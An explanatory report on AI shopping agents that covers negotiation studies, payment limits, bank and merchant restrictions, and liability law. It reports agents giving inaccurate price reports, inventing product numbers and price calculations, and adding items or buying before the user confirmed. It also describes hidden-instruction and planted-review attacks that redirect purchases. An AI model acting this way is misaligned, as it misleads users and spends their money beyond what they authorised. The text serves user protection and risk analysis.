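A budget can affect how hard an agent looks for a good price. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. They gave the buyer's agent the retail price and a budget, and the seller's agent the retail price and an estimated wholesale cost. Budgets ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. Negotiations that reached 30 rounds without agreement ended with no deal.

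The share of deals that exceeded the buyer's budget ranged from 0.36% for GPT-4o mini to 11.76% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. It was 2.18% for GPT-4.1 and 2.73% for OpenAI's o3. Every violation happened when the budget was below the retail price, so the agent should have walked away if it couldn't get a discount. A card limit would have declined most of these payments, because it applies regardless of what the seller tells the agent.

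A generous budget led some weaker models to pay more than the retail price. They had often revealed their budget to the seller first, though their instructions told them not to unless necessary. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini did not overpay in this way.

Agents also got smaller discounts when they had more to spend, with a gap of nearly nine percentage points between the highest and lowest average discounts. This may be partly because a buyer with a low budget can only agree to a low price. But Zhu and colleagues found that buyers with ample budgets tended to accept a price as soon as it was affordable, although they had been instructed to get the lowest one.

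It therefore makes sense to separate the price the agent aims for from the most it can pay. The user can ask for a present at around $45 and set the payment software to refuse anything above $55. If the user tells the agent only that it may spend $55, it may treat that as the target. The experiment used only models that are now old, and it is more relevant to second-hand goods and quotes such as the plumber's than to the domain and the train, where prices are usually fixed.

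### Tests with real goods

In December 2025, Anthropic had AI agents buy and sell real belongings for its employees. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each received a $100 budget and spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then negotiated without asking for approval. In the market whose deals counted, the agents agreed on 186 sales worth just over $4,000 in total, and participants were broadly satisfied.

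Anthropic also ran three parallel markets to compare models. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. Across repeated sales of the same items, buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less on average than buyers with Haiku, a substantial difference when the median item cost $12.

The participants didn't seem to notice the difference, giving Opus deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. Satisfaction is a poor test of whether an assistant is overpaying when the user has no second price for comparison. Telling the agent to bargain aggressively produced no statistically significant saving for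 buyers.

One agent correctly judged its user's taste in snowboards but bought him one identical to a board he already owned. Someone shopping for the sister's present could make the same mistake. A stronger model might search old emails to see whether she already has the vase, but it still can't know about presents that nobody mentioned in writing.

Project Deal's volunteers were a small group of employees of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and the market was friendly. Anthropic said it did not recommend letting agents act without approval in this way.

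An earlier experiment tested whether procedures could make an agent more dependable. Anthropic first had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its office, and it lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5 took over with better tools and weeks with losses became rare. One of the most effective changes was making the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting a customer. The agent had no access to a payment interface, so a person still had to approve its stock purchases.

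Anthropic also added an AI "chief executive" to supervise the shopkeeper. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the supervisor approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic attributed some of this to both agents using the same model and sharing its blind spots. Several things changed during the experiment, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Still, the experiment suggests that a fixed check, such as comparing a ticket's date with the calendar, is more useful than asking a second copy of the same model whether the purchase looks sensible.

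### Unrequested steps and inaccurate reports

An inaccurate report can hide any of the other mistakes. Besides giving the wrong total for the eggs, Operator told The Washington Post's columnist that an internet plan cost $13 a month. It had missed a minus sign, and the page was offering a saving of $13. When the columnist asked for the full price with taxes and fees, Operator gave the correct total and said the price would rise by $16 after an introductory period. Asking for an itemised total made the agent check again and gave the user figures to compare with the page.

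*Shopping Companion* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a user wanted a breast pump and a washing-machine cleaner for no more than $19 after a voucher. The agent looked up the user's preferences but never searched the shop. It then recommended a bundle, complete with price calculations, using product numbers it had made up. This mistake would be caught at the checkout, because the agent couldn't buy products that didn't exist. But if an agent wrongly said that a real ticket was refundable, the user might not find out until they tried to return it.

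*Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) compared agents' answers and actions with the shop's records. GPT-OSS, an older model that OpenAI lets anyone download, made 15.3% of its basket additions before the customer had confirmed them. Adding an item to a basket doesn't charge the customer, but the same kind of early action led to the egg purchase.

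An agent can harm the user as much by leaving out a fact as by stating a false one. For example, an agent that couldn't open the user's calendar might guess the travel date and report only that it had booked the train.

### Which mistakes better models can fix

Models have improved most on tasks with one clearly correct answer. In one ACES test, eight listings were identical except that one was 1% cheaper. Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose the cheaper one 63.7% of the time, Sonnet 3.7 21.0% and Sonnet 4 only 0.5%. GPT-4o failed 25.8% of the time and GPT-4.1 9.3%. When the user gave a budget or a brand that only one product matched, all the newer models chose correctly every time.

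Newer models did not improve on every task. When one product had a slightly higher rating than seven otherwise identical ones, Sonnet 3.7 failed to choose it 6.7% of the time and Sonnet 4 failed 28.7% of the time. Some models identified a better offer but dismissed it as a display error or described the difference as too small to matter. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* also reports that a model update can sharply change an agent's product preferences, so a user who has come to trust an assistant to choose presents has reason to check its choices again after an update.

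Vague requests are harder to fix because the user may be the only one who knows the missing information. *CARTBench* (November 2026), a test of shopping advice, found that every model it evaluated sometimes treated guesses about the user's preferences, possessions or needs as facts. Every model also sometimes assured the user that a product would suit them when the product description didn't justify it.

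The open-weight study shows a similar weakness. Gemma 4 26B, one of Google's downloadable models, scored 0.59 on direct purchases but 0.27 when the customer wanted to explore a little first. GPT-OSS fell from 0.59 to 0.42. Both scored higher on orders with several items than on light exploration, which suggests that working out what the customer wanted was harder than handling a longer order.

An agent can ask too few questions or too many. *RealWorldShop* (2026) marks an agent down for recommending a product before settling an essential requirement, and for questioning an impatient customer too much. Its examples of failure include agents that kept recommending old options after the customer changed the requirements. For the train, the agent should ask about the date if the calendar leaves any doubt, but it doesn't need to ask about the seat.

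Sometimes a shop's page leaves out a charge that the agent needs to know. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) describes an agent that has read everything a site shows about a stay but still can't tell whether it fits the budget. A careful human buyer couldn't tell either. The agent should leave the room unbooked and tell the user which charge is missing.

### Rewriting the train request

Suppose the user writes, "Get me a train to my sister's for her birthday weekend, nothing too expensive." If the birthday falls on a Wednesday, either weekend could be right. The agent might buy a single or a return ticket, and the user has given no figure that would make a $130 fare clearly wrong. A better version would be:

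> Buy one adult single ticket to my sister's city for Saturday 12 December 2026, leaving between 9:00 and 10:30. The total, including fees, must be no more than $95. Before paying, copy the stations, weekday, date, departure time, number of tickets, refund terms and total from the payment page. If anything is missing or doesn't match my request, don't pay. Tell me what the problem is.

Most of the mistakes in the table would now show up as a difference between the request and the booking. Stating the weekday also makes it easier to catch many date errors, including the user's own. If the user had typed "Saturday 13 December", the agent could see that the weekday didn't match the date and ask. An error of exactly one week would leave the weekday unchanged, so somebody still has to compare the full date.

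The agent may copy a detail incorrectly, as Operator did with the price of the eggs. If the railway's payment page gives the date and total in a form that ordinary code can read, the code can compare them with the request. Otherwise, the user should check the page before approving the payment.

If the user only wants to know a fare, the request should begin with "Find the price, but don't buy a ticket". For a sister's gift, the user can specify a price, a delivery date and anything she already owns, then choose from three options. That would catch a duplicate or a late delivery, but the user can't tell whether the sister will like a vase by checking it against the request.

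## Banks, shops and liability for an agent's purchases

Even if an agent picks the right train on the right day, it may fail to buy the ticket because the bank or the railway refuses to deal with it. If it buys the wrong ticket, the law and the card networks' rules determine whether the user can recover the $90. The outcome depends largely on the user having chosen to give the agent access.

### Banks that keep agents out of accounts

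In one week of October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab said that outside agents could not move customers' money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Schwab was blocking Meta's Muse dozens of times a week.

The banks gave different reasons for restricting agents. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that letting in any outside agent was "just too risky" and warned of "rogue agents". A spokesperson said the bank stops agents that sign in with a customer's own credentials, according to *‘You don’t want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026). Citi said it wanted to safeguard customers' accounts and information. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America will keep its restriction until it has worked out who is liable for payments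 an AI authorises, and that it wants a person to approve money leaving an account.

An assistant can still read balances despite the restrictions. JPMorgan and Citi let customers share data through open banking providers, which connect apps to bank accounts with the customer's permission. An assistant could therefore check whether the user can afford the train, but not pay the railway by bank transfer.

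On 22 October, *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (PYMNTS, 2026) cited an Axios report that major banks were detecting and removing agents that had been acting in customers' accounts. Six days later, Bank of America told customers to stop giving agents their banking passwords (Collins, 2026, *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords*).

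### Cards are a different matter

A bank that keeps agents out of its accounts may still let them pay with its cards. Agents were shopping with cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citi in November, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. JPMorgan was the exception, blocking purchases when a customer had given an agent the card number.

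JPMorgan may not keep agents away from its cards for long. On 7 December, PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Talks With LLMs to Embed Cards in AI Agents* (2026) relayed a report that the bank was negotiating with leading technology companies to let their agents pay with Chase cards. JPMorgan seems to object more to agents using a copied card number than to agents buying things.

A user with a Citi credit card could probably let the assistant pay the railway, but a user with a Chase card might have the same payment declined. A ban on agents using card numbers is also harder to enforce than a ban on agents signing in, because an agent that types the number into an ordinary checkout form can look much like its owner.

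### Are the banks protecting customers or deposits?

The banks have good security reasons for their caution. An agent with its owner's banking password can usually do everything the owner can, with no way to restrict it to one payee or $90. In September, a coalition of global banks warned that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*). Hong also cites a Cloud Security Alliance note about a criminal campaign in which three AI agents allegedly helped breach at least 27 organisations and steal more than 600,000 card records. That is good evidence that criminals use agents, but it doesn't show that customers' own assistants are dangerous.

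The banks also have money at stake. Albu describes a report in which the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, warned that assistants could automatically move idle cash into accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%. The average US current account pays 0.1%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on all of it would cost them about $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. This is a worst case, since many customers would leave their money where it is, but even a fraction of that cost would give the banks a strong reason to keep agents out.

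JPMorgan is building Smart Cash, a tool for moving idle cash, and Schwab is introducing an assistant called Charley. Customers may therefore have to choose between their bank's assistant and none. A bank has little reason to offer an assistant that recommends a better rate elsewhere.

The banks could have both motives. Lost deposits explain the blocks on accounts better than they explain JPMorgan's block on card numbers, because a bank normally earns a fee when somebody pays with its card. Albu says regulators privately welcomed the account restrictions, which suggests that the security concerns are at least partly genuine.

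There are safe alternatives to blocking agents entirely. The German company Scalable Capital opened its investment platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August. Users had to approve each trade, and the assistants couldn't make payments or withdraw money. Robinhood keeps an agent's money in a separate account with hard spending limits and a button to shut the agent off, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. US banks could offer similar controls if their main worry is an agent with too much access.

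### How an approved agent identifies itself

Visa and Mastercard want shops and issuers to be able to distinguish a known agent from any other program. Visa's programme for agents is called Intelligent Commerce, and its method for identifying them to shops is the Trusted Agent Protocol, which it published in October 2025. It works like this:

1. Visa vets the company behind the agent and lists the agent's public key in a directory.
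2. When the agent visits a shop, it signs its web request with the matching secret key. The signature covers the shop's address, the time and a number that the agent uses only once. It also indicates whether the agent has come to browse or to pay.
3. The shop, or the security company that screens its traffic, looks up the public key and checks the signature.
4. The agent pays with a token that stands in for the user's card number.

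A thief who copies the signed request can't reuse it later at the same shop or use it at another, where the address wouldn't match.

Mastercard's equivalent, Agent Pay, registers agents before they can pay. It then issues an "Agentic Token", a substitute card number tied to one agent and one user's card. The agent can enter the token in an ordinary card form, with a one-time code in place of the printed security code, so the shop doesn't need new software. The issuer can see that a registered agent made the purchase, which it couldn't tell from a typed card number.

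Meta is also developing an identification protocol called Poppy with Sierra, a company that makes customer service AI. A personal agent would use Poppy to tell a company that it is acting for a customer and has the customer's permission.

All of these methods identify the agent at the checkout, but they don't show whether it is doing what the user wants. A registered agent misled by a planted review may be more likely to complete a bad purchase, because the shop trusts it. An OpenClaw program on someone's home computer may be unregistered even if its owner has given it careful instructions.

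### How shops refuse agents

Shops without such a system have to guess whether a visitor is an agent. They can look for visits from data centres, browser settings typical of automated software, or forms filled in faster than a person could type. If they suspect an agent, they can show a puzzle, ask for a new sign-in or cancel the order. An agent in a remote browser is fairly easy to spot this way, but one in the user's own browser is much harder to detect unless it identifies itself, because it has the user's cookies and home internet address.

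Amazon blocked Muse from its marketplace in September 2026. Its reason, according to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026), was that the agent appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Like the banks, Amazon also has a commercial concern, because an outside agent may bypass both Amazon's own assistant, Rufus, and the advertisements on Amazon's pages.

Amazon had already sued Perplexity over its Comet browser in November 2025, under federal and Californian laws against unauthorised access to computers. Amazon complained that Comet's agent entered customers' accounts while presenting itself as an ordinary Chrome browser, and that Perplexity had ignored requests to stop. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a customer should have the same access as the customer, and that Amazon wanted to keep shoppers looking at advertisements.

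On 9 March 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco sided with Amazon in a preliminary order that required Perplexity to keep Comet's agent out of password-protected Amazon accounts. The judge found that the agent probably had the customer's permission but not Amazon's, and that it needed both. The order did not finally decide whether Perplexity had broken the law, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the order later that month while it considered Perplexity's challenge.

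The dispute also matters to users, though they weren't sued. If a shop can refuse permission to an agent, a user can't insist on sending an assistant, even with an account, a valid card and a clear wish to buy. The safest purchases to hand to an assistant are from shops that openly accept agents. If the user's railway doesn't accept them, the assistant can still find the train and leave the user to buy the ticket.

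### The American tests for an unauthorised payment

Panellists at a banking conference in November discussed how banks could verify what a shopper had authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). A signed mandate could help, but under US law, liability depends mainly on who had authority to use the card.

Regulation E covers debit cards, most prepaid cards and electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one that is initiated "by a person other than the consumer without actual authority" and gives the consumer no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by a person "who was furnished the access device" by the consumer, until the consumer tells the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. An access device can be a card, a code or any other means of reaching the account.

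Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, defines unauthorised use as use by someone "who does not have actual, implied, or apparent authority" and, again, from which the cardholder receives no benefit. If a cardholder's behaviour gives a shop good reason to believe that someone is allowed to use the card, that person can have apparent authority even if the cardholder didn't actually consent.

The official commentary on both regulations covers a person, such as a family member or co-worker, who receives a card from its owner and spends more than the owner allowed. The owner is liable for the extra spending until notifying the bank. Neither definition was written with AI agents in mind. The three cases below run from the easiest for the user to win to the hardest.

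### A thief copies the card number

If a thief finds the virtual card's number in a chat log and spends $180 at an electronics shop, the payment is unauthorised under both regulations because the thief had no authority and the user received nothing.

With a debit card, the user generally owes nothing if a thief used only the number and the user reports the charge within 60 days of the bank sending the statement. If the thief took the card itself, the user can lose up to $50 if they report it within two business days of discovering the theft, and up to $500 if they report it later but within the 60 days. The user can lose everything the thief takes after the 60 days and before the user notifies the bank. With a credit card, the legal maximum is $50, and the user usually owes nothing if the thief used only the number online.

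Under Regulation E's commentary, negligence can't increase the consumer's liability, even if the bank argues that the user was careless to give the number to an AI system. The user gave the number to the assistant, not to the thief, and the commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person who made it got the access device through fraud or robbery.

A user is more likely to miss the deadline if the assistant handles the post. In *Minskoff v. American Express* (1996), an employee had fraudulently obtained a company credit card and run up charges for months. The federal appeals court held that a cardholder who fails to examine statements can create apparent authority for later charges. Although that case involved a human thief, a user whose assistant files every statement unread could face the same argument.

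### A stranger deceives the agent

Suppose a hidden instruction makes the agent buy a $48 vase and send it to a stranger, much as Zenity's researchers did on Amazon. The user gave the agent the card but didn't ask for this purchase and doesn't receive the vase.

Banks can argue that they aren't liable for an agent's purchase if the user gave the agent the card and hadn't told the bank to stop accepting its payments. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA), which represents large retail banks, makes this case in a white paper. It warns that the legal limits on consumers' losses "may not apply when agents are involved", since a consumer who gives somebody a card may be liable for purchases they didn't intend that person to make. *AI agents are going to test the limits of bank compliance*, an opinion article in American Banker, similarly argues that banks may not be liable for some of these losses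 under either regulation.

The user can argue that the stranger caused the payment, by using fraud to reach the account through the agent, and never had permission to use the card. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for both rules, said in 2021 that a transfer can be unauthorised when a fraudster tricks a consumer into sharing login details and then uses them to make the transfer. But here the agent makes the transfer, with access the user actually gave it.

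The user's argument is weaker for a credit card because of apparent authority. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company had let a pilot use its credit card to buy fuel for some flights but not others. The pilot charged about $89,000 for flights the company hadn't approved. A federal appeals court held the company liable because it had voluntarily given the pilot the card and sellers couldn't know about the restriction. A shop that sells a vase to an agent with a working card is in much the same position as those sellers.

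A court could still distinguish a pilot who abuses a card from a program that a criminal has taken over, so the question remains open. A user with only $48 at stake is unlikely to pay for a lawsuit to settle it.

A planted review leaves the user in a worse position than a hidden instruction does. The user asked for a present, let the agent choose it and received it, so the payment for the sister's badly made vase is authorised on almost any interpretation. Because the user's complaint is about the goods, it has to go to the shop.

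### An honest agent buys the wrong ticket

In the last case, nobody deceives the agent, but it books the train for 19 December instead of 12 December. The user gave it the card to buy a ticket, so this looks like the case of the co-worker who goes beyond their instructions, and the user pays.

Consumers may not always bear this loss. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw warns in *New Reg E Liability* (2026) that banks "may unwittingly find themselves underwriting the risk" of agents' errors. One possible argument for the user relies on Regulation E's definition of a "person", which covers human beings and organisations but not software. If the exception for people who were given the card doesn't extend to software, the user could claim that the agent acted without actual authority. The bank would have two good replies. It could argue that the company running the agent is the person who received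 the card, or that the agent is the user's tool and the user therefore made the payment. The second reply applies especially well to a program such as OpenClaw running on the user's own computer.

Contract law supports treating the agent as a tool. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law under which software can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what it did. The Act's official comments add that "the employer of a tool is responsible for the results obtained". New York has not adopted the Act, but a federal law also recognises contracts made by electronic agents, provided the agent's actions are legally attributable to the person bound. The railway can therefore hold the user to the ticket purchase.

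Under the Act, an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's software can cancel the transaction if the software gave no chance to correct the error and the individual reports it promptly, returns what they received and hasn't benefited from it. This rule suits a person who types the wrong date into the railway's website, but it is a poor fit for the agent's mistake, because the individual didn't make the error and most checkouts show a confirmation page where the agent could have caught it.

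Ordinary contract law may also help when the seller should have noticed the mistake. Dickinson Bradshaw describes an AI ordering system that put 260 chicken nuggets on one restaurant order, which human staff could easily recognise as an error. But a railway has no reason to question one ticket for a Saturday in December, so the user's best hope is the railway's refund policy. This is why the request in the previous section included an instruction to copy the refund terms before paying.

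### What the banks' new terms can change

Several banks have tried to settle these questions in their contracts. The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) reported in November that major US banks were making customers fully liable for mistaken transfers by AI assistants.

Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on 24 November. Its customer notice, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), says that requests through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The agreement itself is firmer and deems such requests to be "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification", according to *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026). Citi went further and made the customer responsible even if someone hacks the agent, according to a Korean-language article, *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026).

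These terms probably have less effect than they appear to, because the federal statute behind Regulation E forbids any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under it. If a thief steals a login from a hacked agent and empties the account, the payment may well be unauthorised whatever the customer agreed to. The terms matter more for an honest mistake, where the law already tends to favour the bank. They govern online access to accounts, so a Citi credit card purchase at a shop may fall under a different agreement.

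In December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining the banks' liability rules. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) identified California as one of those regulators. The state is asking whether the banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers. Until this is settled, a user who stops trusting an assistant should notify the bank as well as switch the assistant off, because under Regulation E the agent's authority ends when the bank is notified.

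### What a chargeback can recover

A user can get a refund without winning a legal argument, because chargebacks follow the card networks' own dispute rules. Visa sorts disputes into fraud, authorisation, processing errors and consumer disputes, and the user's bank has to pick a category that fits.

| What happened | Possible dispute | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A thief used the card number | Fraud | The user must report it in time |
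| A hidden instruction sent a vase to a stranger | Fraud | The user gave the agent the card |
| A planted review sold the user a poor vase | Goods not as described | The vase may match its listing |
| The agent booked the wrong Saturday | None | The railway supplied what the agent ordered |
| A frozen page led the agent to place two orders | None, unless the shop charged twice for one order | The shop has two valid orders |
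| The merchant took money without approval from the issuer | Authorisation | The user has to notice the charge |
| The present never arrived | Goods not received | The shop may have proof of delivery |

Reporting the wrong ticket as fraud would be a false claim, and the shop may be able to disprove it. Under Visa's rules, a shop can defeat some fraud disputes by showing that the same customer made at least two earlier, undisputed purchases with matching details, such as the same device or internet address. An agent running in the user's own browser leaves those same details, so the shop could also defeat an honest fraud claim from a user whose agent was hijacked.

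Under Regulation Z, US credit card holders can also dispute a charge for goods that the shop didn't deliver as agreed, usually by writing to the issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge. They can raise some complaints about the quality of the goods with the issuer too, but generally only if they bought the goods in their home state or within 100 miles of home and paid more than $50, so the $48 vase would not qualify.

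Visa and Mastercard promise cardholders "zero liability" for unauthorised payments. This covers a thief's purchases and might cover those an agent makes because of a hidden instruction, but it doesn't cover an agent's mistakes, such as picking the wrong Saturday. Companies that offer agents tend to put the remaining risk on the user. Robinhood's customers assume "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent", and Google and Link also hold users responsible for mistaken purchases.

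### Virtual cards that count as commercial

Merchants told The Wall Street Journal that the one-time virtual cards Stripe issues to agents count as commercial cards and cost more to accept, according to PYMNTS. Some shops may therefore prefer to refuse them. The commercial classification could also affect the user's protection.

Legal protection depends mainly on what the credit or account is for. Regulation Z's $50 limit on unauthorised use applies to business credit cards as well as personal ones, although a company that gives cards to ten or more employees can agree to different terms. The rights to dispute a billing error or raise complaints about goods with the issuer don't apply to business credit. Regulation E covers only accounts that a person opened mainly for personal, family or household purposes, so a business that gives its agent a debit card from a company such as Mercury isn't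 protected by it. Visa's zero-liability promise also excludes some commercial cards.

A purchase through Link involves two payments. The shop charges the virtual card, and Link charges the user's own card or bank account. The user therefore keeps the ordinary consumer rights on their own card. If somebody breaks into the Link account and spends money, the user can report that payment to their bank like any other fraud.

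Recovering money is harder when the shop is at fault. The user's bank would see a payment that the user approved with a fingerprint, while the dispute with the shop concerns a card that Stripe issued, so the user would probably need Link's help to get the money back. Before using any virtual card for an assistant, it is worth checking whether the card's agreement is for consumers or businesses and who handles disputes about goods.

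### Authentication and refunds in Europe and Britain

European and British law puts more weight on how the user approved the payment. Most online payments need strong customer authentication, which means at least two of three kinds of proof: something the user knows (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). The approval must also be tied to the exact amount and payee, so an added delivery charge may require a new approval, as it does with Link.

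An agent that shops overnight will often have to stop at this check. Exceptions cover small payments (usually up to €30), sellers the user has listed as trusted, and some repeat payments. The domain renewal could qualify under any of these, but the train ticket would qualify only if the user had listed the railway. An agent that reads a texted code could complete part of the check itself, but this would defeat the check's purpose, and the bank might accuse the user of gross negligence for allowing it.

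In the European Union and the United Kingdom, if the user never consented to a payment, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. The user may have to bear up to €50 in the EU or £35 in the UK if a thief used a lost or stolen card, and a user who committed fraud or was grossly negligent can lose the whole amount. The bank must prove that a disputed payment was authenticated, and a record that the card was used doesn't necessarily prove that the user consented. These rules help a user whose card number was copied, but if someone deceived the agent into making a purchase, liability is as uncertain as in the US, because the user may have consented in advance to whatever the agent bought.

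British banks must also reimburse most victims tricked into sending a bank transfer within the UK, up to £85,000. This scheme doesn't cover card payments, and its rules are written for cases where a criminal deceives a person, so it's unclear whether they apply when an agent pays a forged invoice. British credit card holders can hold the card issuer liable for a seller's breach of contract or false statements, but only when the item costs more than £100, and none of the three errands is likely to cost that much.

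In practice, US and European protections differ most when the purchase was an honest mistake. Consumers in the EU and the UK can return most goods they buy online within 14 days without giving a reason. The user could send back the overpriced vase or an unwanted scarf, though they may have to pay the postage. The US has no such general right. The European rule doesn't cover train tickets, so a user in Paris or London whose agent buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong Saturday is in much the same position as one in New York.

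European law also gives customers more choice over who can make payments from their accounts. Banks in the EU must generally let a licensed payment company start a transfer that the customer has agreed to, and can refuse access only for justified reasons such as fraud. An AI company would need such a licence, or a partner that has one. A bank couldn't turn that partner away merely to keep the deposits.

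## Choosing a limit and deciding when to raise it

How much an assistant is likely to cost its user depends on how often it makes mistakes, how often someone successfully attacks it, and how much money is at stake each time. A user can roughly estimate all three before choosing a limit.

### Expected monthly loss

The expected loss in a month is

*n* × *e* × *c* + *a* × *X*

where *n* is the number of purchases, *e* the share that go wrong, *c* the average cost of a mistake that the user can't recover, *a* the chance of a successful attack that month, and *X* the exposure. The second part assumes that a successful attacker takes everything within reach, so it is probably too high.

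Good values for *e* don't exist yet. There is no historical rate for agents that pay an honest seller for the wrong thing, according to *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling payments between agents. It therefore tries rates from 0.5% to 20%. The table below rests on these assumptions:

- The user spends 80% of the limit each month.
- 3% of purchases go wrong, and the user recovers half the money.
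- The chance of a successful attack is 0.2% a month. This corresponds to one skilled attempt a month against a model as resistant as Opus 5 was in Gray Swan's test.
- Other routes add $240 to the exposure with a separate browser profile and email address, or $6,900 with the user's everyday profile and inbox, as in the earlier exposure table.

| Monthly limit | Mistakes | Attacks, separate profile | Total, separate profile | Attacks, everyday profile | Total, everyday profile |
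|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $0.60 | $0.58 | $1.18 | $13.90 | $14.50 |
| $200 | $2.40 | $0.88 | $3.28 | $14.20 | $16.60 |
| $2,000 | $24.00 | $4.48 | $28.48 | $17.80 | $41.80 |

A user with a $200 limit and an everyday profile would save $2.10 a month by cutting the limit to $50, but $13.32 by moving the assistant to a separate profile. With a $2,000 limit and a separate profile, mistakes make up most of the expected loss, so clearer requests and careful approval help more than further protection against attackers.

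The dollar figures are much less certain than that comparison. Mistakes under a $200 limit would cost $0.40 a month at the low end of the *RAILS* range and $16 at the high end. If attacks were ten times as likely, the total for the everyday profile would rise from $16.60 to $144.40.

The average loss also doesn't show how much a user could lose in a single month. Under these assumptions, a user with the everyday profile and a $200 limit loses nothing to attackers in 499 months out of 500, and up to $7,100 in the other one. The user should therefore ask whether they could afford to lose the whole exposure. Somebody who couldn't pay the rent after losing $2,240 shouldn't set a $2,000 limit, even with a separate profile.

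The same arithmetic can show whether protection is worth its price. In a simulation in *Quantifying Trust* (2026), a user estimates the failure rate from 100 past transactions and buys cover if

α × amount × failure rate > premium

where α is 1 for someone who cares only about the average and higher for someone more cautious. A refundable train fare is a kind of cover. With a $90 ticket and a 3% error rate, the expected loss is $2.70, so a refundable fare is worth $2 extra but not $5. For a user with α = 2, it is worth $5 as well.

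### Does a small limit make the risk acceptable?

One view is that people can sensibly use these assistants now if they set a small limit. With a separate profile, the three errands have an expected loss of $3.28 a month, less than many delivery charges, and even a disastrous month would cost about $440.

The best models are also careful with money in tests. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 models 80 payment tasks each. The agents bought data with real stablecoins from simulated sellers, some of which tried to overcharge them or bill them twice. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each passed 79 tasks and made no payment or budget errors. GPT-6 Luna passed only two of the 26 tasks designed around dishonest sellers. The budgets were small, each model attempted each task once, and the researchers work for BlockRun, which runs the gateway the models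 used. The results support trusting some models with small sums, but they don't show how those models would handle booking a $2,000 holiday.

One objection is that a spending limit misses the larger harm. Zenity's attack on Claude exposed the user's email and files but took no money, so the formula above would put the loss at zero. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) handles this by letting a system count money, lost data and legal exposure separately when they have no common unit. A user can still try to put a price on the data. If they would pay $5,000 to keep a stranger from copying years of email, a 0.2% monthly chance of that adds $10 to the expected loss, about three times the $3.28, and lowering the card limit would not reduce that $10.

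Which view is right depends on what the assistant can already access. If it already reads the user's inbox, adding a $200 card raises the expected loss by about $2.80 a month and barely changes the privacy risk. If the user hasn't yet connected the inbox, connecting it is a more serious decision than adding the card, and an assistant can do a lot of shopping without it.

### What a clean record proves

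A user may want to raise the limit after months without a mistake. Suppose every purchase has the same chance *p* of going wrong. The chance of *n* clean purchases in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the error rate:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had done more than 30 operations without a disastrous complication. After 30 purchases without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 10%. After 100 it could be 3%, and after 300, 1%. A user with three errands a month needs almost three years to reach 100, while a household with 40 purchases a month needs about two and a half months. The three best models in the BlockRun test made no money errors in 80 tasks, but their true error rate on tasks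 of that kind could still be as high as 3.75%.

A purchase counts as clean only if somebody checked it. If the user notices half of all mistakes, the error rate could still be 6% after 100 apparently clean purchases, because the rule bounds only the rate of mistakes the user notices. Overpaying is especially easy to miss.

The rule also requires independent events with a constant probability, as O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* points out. Attacks break that condition, since 100 purchases without a problem may only mean that nobody has attacked yet. For example, Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah, had been running that service for about three months without a reported serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system still found potential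 vulnerabilities.

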